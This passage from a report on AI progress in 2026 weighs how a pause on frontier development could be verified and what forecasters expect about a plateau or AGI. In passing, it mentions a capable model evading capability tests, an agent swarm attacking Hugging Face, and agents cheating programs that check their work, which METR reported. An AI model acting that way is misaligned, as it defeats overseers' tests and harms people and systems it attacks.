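A halt would last only if every developer near the frontier took part. Amodei writes that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six months to a year. If only the American companies stopped and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the frontier would start moving again within about a year. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, TheZvi thinks the American lead is larger and doubts China would push the frontier much further. Chinese developers would also lose the stronger models whose output they can learn from. These points suggest that progress would slow after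 an American halt, but not that it would stop.

Even within one country, competitors that agree to limit their products may break antitrust law. Amodei therefore suggests limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. He also warns that authoritarian governments might secretly break an agreement.

Verification is meant to deal with that risk. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* points out that technical checks made nuclear agreements possible between governments that did not trust each other. Frontier AI training also depends on equipment that can be inspected, because it needs large numbers of specialised chips, nearly all made by TSMC. Governments could register chips at the factory, track their sale and inspect large data centres. Inspectors would also have to establish what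 the chips were doing, since the same chips can train new models or run existing ones for customers.

Better algorithms make these checks less effective over time. Suppose a country hides 1,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 in training. The table shows how long those chips would need to reproduce a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train when the halt began, if algorithms kept improving threefold a year.

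| Years into the halt | Compute needed | Time on 1,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 8 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 11 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 weeks |

A fixed limit on computing power would therefore stay effective for a few years at most, unless governments kept lowering it or also slowed research on algorithms. The table probably overstates the problem, because if large training runs were banned, researchers would have fewer experiments to learn from, and methods that work best at large scale would help less.

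Research on algorithms is much harder to observe than a data centre. A new method may need only a few lines of code and a few chips, and a researcher could memorise it and take it elsewhere. A rule could limit the computing power for experiments or ban the use of frontier models in capability research, but enforcing it would require monitoring what researchers do. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. TheZvi writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Rival governments would have even more to hide from each other's inspectors.

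A strict halt would be easier to enforce with a cap on computing power than with the capability thresholds Amodei prefers. Under his approach, a regulator could block models that pass a threshold without matching improvements in safety, though he gives no values for the thresholds. This would let harmless large models go ahead. But inspectors can count chips before training begins, whereas they can test a model's abilities only once it has acquired them, and a capable model might evade the tests.

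### Competition against a long halt

Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that developers can build it safely. Anthropic also argues that democracies must lead in AI and should keep their advantage in computing power.

Amodei wants to coordinate with Beijing on safety while keeping American controls on chip exports, which makes agreement with China harder. Beijing could see this as an offer to freeze the race while China is behind, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China has called pacing a "Cold War tactic". VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

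Companies that pause alone also lose ground to competitors. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to delay its next model. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, and its new shareholders presumably expect its growth to continue. It has also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power, which would be very hard to pay for if its models stopped improving.

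### What a serious accident could change

Most of the 2026 pauses followed an incident, although none of those incidents killed anyone or did great economic damage. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An incident on that scale could change what voters and governments are willing to accept.

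The American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed safeguards but not a halt. He said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He wants the G20 countries to agree on an AI compact in Manchester in November 2027. Its four proposed safeguards are human control, openness about risks, independent assessment and public benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

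The response to an accident would depend on whom people blamed. Governments might treat it as one company's failure and punish only that company. If a hostile state had used AI in an attack, other governments might speed up their own work on AI defences.

Countries responded unevenly to the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011. Japan eventually shut down all its reactors and had none running for almost two years from September 2013. China suspended approvals for new plants but resumed them in 2012. A similarly uneven halt to AI development would leave some developers free to build more capable systems.

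Preparation would also matter, because an accident could create the political will for a halt within weeks, but registering chips and agreeing on inspections would take much longer. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now.

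## How likely do forecasters think a stall is?

None of the main forecasts of AI progress gives a probability for a plateau. Forecasters have mostly estimated when AI will match people, and those who give a late date may still expect progress to continue. The OECD describes a stall in detail and considers it plausible, but declines to say how likely it is.

### The OECD's stall scenario

Bengio and colleagues summarise four OECD scenarios for 2030. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) gives the full versions, using evidence up to October 2025. The last column shows the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI would complete with a 50% success rate by mid-2030.

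| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, with detailed prompting and checking | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Assist with clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work | over a month |

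The OECD's days have 24 hours, so "2 days" means at least 48 hours of work, which is more than a normal work week.

In the stall scenario, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They have broad knowledge and can do some university-level mathematics, but they still make things up, cannot learn new skills on the job, and lose coherence on long tasks. Robots can do only simple tasks in controlled settings. Companies keep building products on the existing models, so AI use still spreads.

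This could happen for several reasons. Larger models and more training in reasoning might stop improving capability, or developers might run short of computing power or data. Investors might withdraw, researchers might find nothing as important as the transformer, or governments might stall development, deliberately or not. Hobbs and colleagues also give two reasons to doubt the scenario, both of which suggest slow progress rather than none. Some useful new methods will probably appear by 2030, and even disappointing returns from scaling would bring small improvements.

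The OECD team interviewed nine experts, whose expectations for 2030 mostly matched the two middle scenarios. Some also found a halt plausible, and others superintelligence by 2030. All had little confidence in their predictions.

The "progress slows" scenario could lead to a plateau after 2030. In it, each doubling of the time horizon takes 30% longer than the one before. If the first doubling starts in August 2025 and takes seven months, the seventh takes 34 months and the eighth takes 44. The horizon would not double in the three years from about late 2033, which is slow enough to count as a plateau in this report.

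### What events have already overtaken

In software, AI passed the level of the OECD's stall scenario within months. The scenario assumed that progress would stop at double GPT-5's original time horizon of 137 minutes. On METR's newer tasks, the equivalent limit is about six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of a work week is already close to what the OECD expected for 2030 if progress slowed.

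AI has also moved far beyond the scenario's university-level problems in mathematics, since GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. In visual computer use, AI is stuck at three-minute tasks in the scenario. If time horizons for visual computer use are still 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, GPT-6 Astra's would be between 24 minutes and an hour.

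Other parts of the scenario still describe AI in late 2026. Models do not learn on the job as people do, and they did worse than people on METR's tests of judgment. One of the OECD's variations on the stall is closer to this mixed picture. In it, AI gets better at coding and mathematics, but the gains don't carry over to other work.

These results rule out a stall at the 2025 level, but not a later one. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau.

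A "Plateau" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has partly matched events. It describes AI agents in 2026 that learn to trick the programs checking their work, and METR did find a lot of cheating that year. But it also describes American investment stalling, whereas the four largest spenders planned an increase of 77%. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* doesn't include a stall, and progress only slows even in its least advanced group of scenarios.

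### When forecasters expect AGI

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events of all kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the survey held from 20 April to 11 May, which included 264 experts and superforecasters who had also taken part in the first survey in 2025.

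The survey asked how likely it is that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60% by those years.

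The community on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, expects AGI much earlier. In July 2026, its forecast for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters. This would be one system that passes several tests, including a text conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person. The forecast for a stronger version, which must also assemble a model car, was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

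AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave a much later date, 2116, for a 50% chance of full automation of every occupation, although the two milestones sound similar. AI Impacts told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their answers leave out some possible causes of a stall.

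The AI Futures Project has published some of the earliest dates. Its *AI 2027* scenario, from April 2025, has AI take over AI research during 2027 and reach superintelligence by about the end of that year. In the group's April 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead estimated that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

| Who answered | When | What they forecast | Median date |
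|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI, including a robotic task | October 2032 |
| AI researchers | Late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
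| AI researchers | Late 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |

In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all shortened their estimates in recent years. It considers none of the groups especially reliable.

### Why a late date does not mean a plateau

Very different paths can lead to AGI in the same year. If AGI requires a time horizon about 4,000 times as long as in 2026 (12 doublings), all three paths below reach it in 2050.

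| Path | Growth in the horizon | Horizon in 2036 (2026 = 1) | Plateau before 2036? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and steady | Doubles every two years | 32 | No |
| Stall and recovery | Doubles yearly to 2032, stops until 2044, then doubles yearly again | 64 | Yes |
| Demanding definition | Doubles yearly, but AI fails in one required occupation until 2050 | 1,024 | No |

In 2036, AI is more capable on the path with a plateau than on the slow and steady path. The third path is possible because the panel's definition requires AI to outperform professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that did so in all but one would not qualify.

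An early date does not rule out a plateau either, since AI could reach AGI in 2032 and stall before superintelligence.

### The questions closest to a stall

One of the panel's early questions described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what share of panelists would, at that point, choose each as the best match for what had happened. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), experts expected 28% to choose slow progress and 23% to choose rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording after readers objected that it had presented these shares as probabilities.

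If everyone were certain that 28% of the panel would choose "slow", the expected share would be 28%, but the chance that most of the panel would choose it would be zero. The "slow" description also includes considerable advances in AI, and panelists who saw a complete stall would have to choose it as the nearest match. Even a true probability for "slow" would therefore cover much more than a plateau.

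A question about METR's 80% time horizon gives a better indication. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of that year but 8 hours only in 2030. These answers imply a doubling time of about three years after 2026, which is on the border of a plateau. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2028, which implies a doubling time of no more than 20 months.

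The experts' answers don't establish that they expected a plateau from 2027, because they answered two separate questions and many may not have checked what growth rate their answers implied. The forecast is probably also out of date. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is likely between 4 and 10 hours, so it may already have passed the level that the median expert expected in 2030.

In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI experts and ten superforecasters about the opposite of a stall, a sharp acceleration in which AI makes as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Bengio and colleagues report median probabilities of 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. The remaining 80% or 92% covers everything from a stall to a doubled pace.

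Individual researchers have been more direct about a slowdown, but they don't give odds for a plateau either. Bengio calls a stall a minority scenario, Ord expects slower progress from 2027, and Todd thinks a considerable slowdown around 2030 is about as likely as AI that speeds up its own development.

### How good the forecasts have been

Experts have often underestimated AI's progress on tests. In a 2022 tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it an 8.6% chance (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that level in July 2025. On 38 of the tournament's questions that could be settled by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both underestimated AI's progress.

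Later forecasts were also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026. Results soon exceeded most of that survey's short-term forecasts. Before the spring 2026 survey had closed, Claude Mythos Preview had almost reached the forecast for the end of the year, with an 80% time horizon that METR estimated at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

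Some forecasters have instead expected progress sooner than it came. When the AI Futures Project last graded *AI 2027*, events were running behind its schedule. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years.

The record is a reason to distrust forecasts that progress on tests, especially in mathematics and coding, will soon stall. It is weaker evidence about work without a clear score, and it comes from years when computing power and investment grew rapidly. Someone who extended the trend would have done well in those years, and would continue to do well until progress stopped.

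### Carlini's case for wide uncertainty

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, argues for taking both extremes seriously in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025). He would not be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most economically useful cognitive work within three to five years, or if they were only better and cheaper in ordinary ways after five years. He expects something in between. He wrote the essay a week before joining Anthropic.

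Carlini begins by noting that physics explains why a tall tower or a hot-air balloon can't reach the moon, but no known law sets a comparable limit for language models. Researchers have proposed many limits that models later passed, and he was wrong about several himself. He still suspects that some obstacle will end exponential growth, though he doesn't know what it will be, because engineers who scale up a technology many times over usually meet problems they did not foresee.

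He illustrates continued growth with machine tools, which engineers use to make more precise machine tools, and a plateau with the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four. Someone extending that trend in the mid-1960s might have expected a moon base, but the share halved within five years and never recovered.

Progress that looks unstoppable can stop when it loses funding, as it did with the moon landings. But Carlini notes that the landings made no money, whereas AI companies now have large revenues. AI is therefore less likely to lose its funding for the same reason, although customers could still decide that the returns are too small.

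Carlini asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name it now and to change their mind if AI passes it. One possible limit he gave was that language models cannot produce new knowledge, but the mathematical results of 2026 make that claim very hard to defend.

### Signs of a fast or slow path

The most detailed list of signs comes from *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025. It defines AGI as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity. On the fast path, AGI arrives no earlier than the end of 2028 unless there are several lucky breakthroughs. On the slow path, AI makes researchers only about twice as productive, and by 2035 it has changed the economy about as much as earlier digital technologies did. AI keeps improving even on this path, which is the slowest the essay could argue for without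 a catastrophe or a deliberate pause.

According to the essay, nearly all of its indicators should show major progress by 2026 if AI is on the fast path. The right-hand column compares the indicators with the evidence in earlier sections.

| Sign of a fast path | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Superhuman scores on very hard reasoning tests | Largely met in mathematics |
| Similar gains on tasks without clear right answers | Not met on METR's tests of judgment |
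| Agents that work coherently for hours, with months in sight | Met on software tests, only partly in real research |
| Use well beyond early adopters | Partly met: 40% of large firms are scaling up agents, but few report higher profits |
| A larger model that improves in many areas at once | Probably met by Claude Mythos |
| Rapid growth in spending on data centres | Met |
| A breakthrough as important as reasoning models every year | Doubtful: agents mostly extend the same methods |
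| Learning on the job | Not met |

AI was therefore ahead of the slow path in late 2026 but had not met all the conditions for the fast one. The unmet conditions mostly concern judgment and learning from experience, which the OECD expects to remain weaknesses if progress stalls.

Spending is a poor early warning of a plateau, because companies order data centres years before they know how capable the resulting models will be. Bengio and colleagues recommend watching performance on real tasks, the pace of new methods and whether new kinds of ability appear. Short-term forecasts can also help, because they can soon be checked. Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest have compared a survey of predictions for 2025 with what happened, and the AI Digest has opened another survey for 2026. If AI fell short of such predictions year after year, that could reveal a slowdown long before anyone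 knew whether AGI would arrive by 2050.
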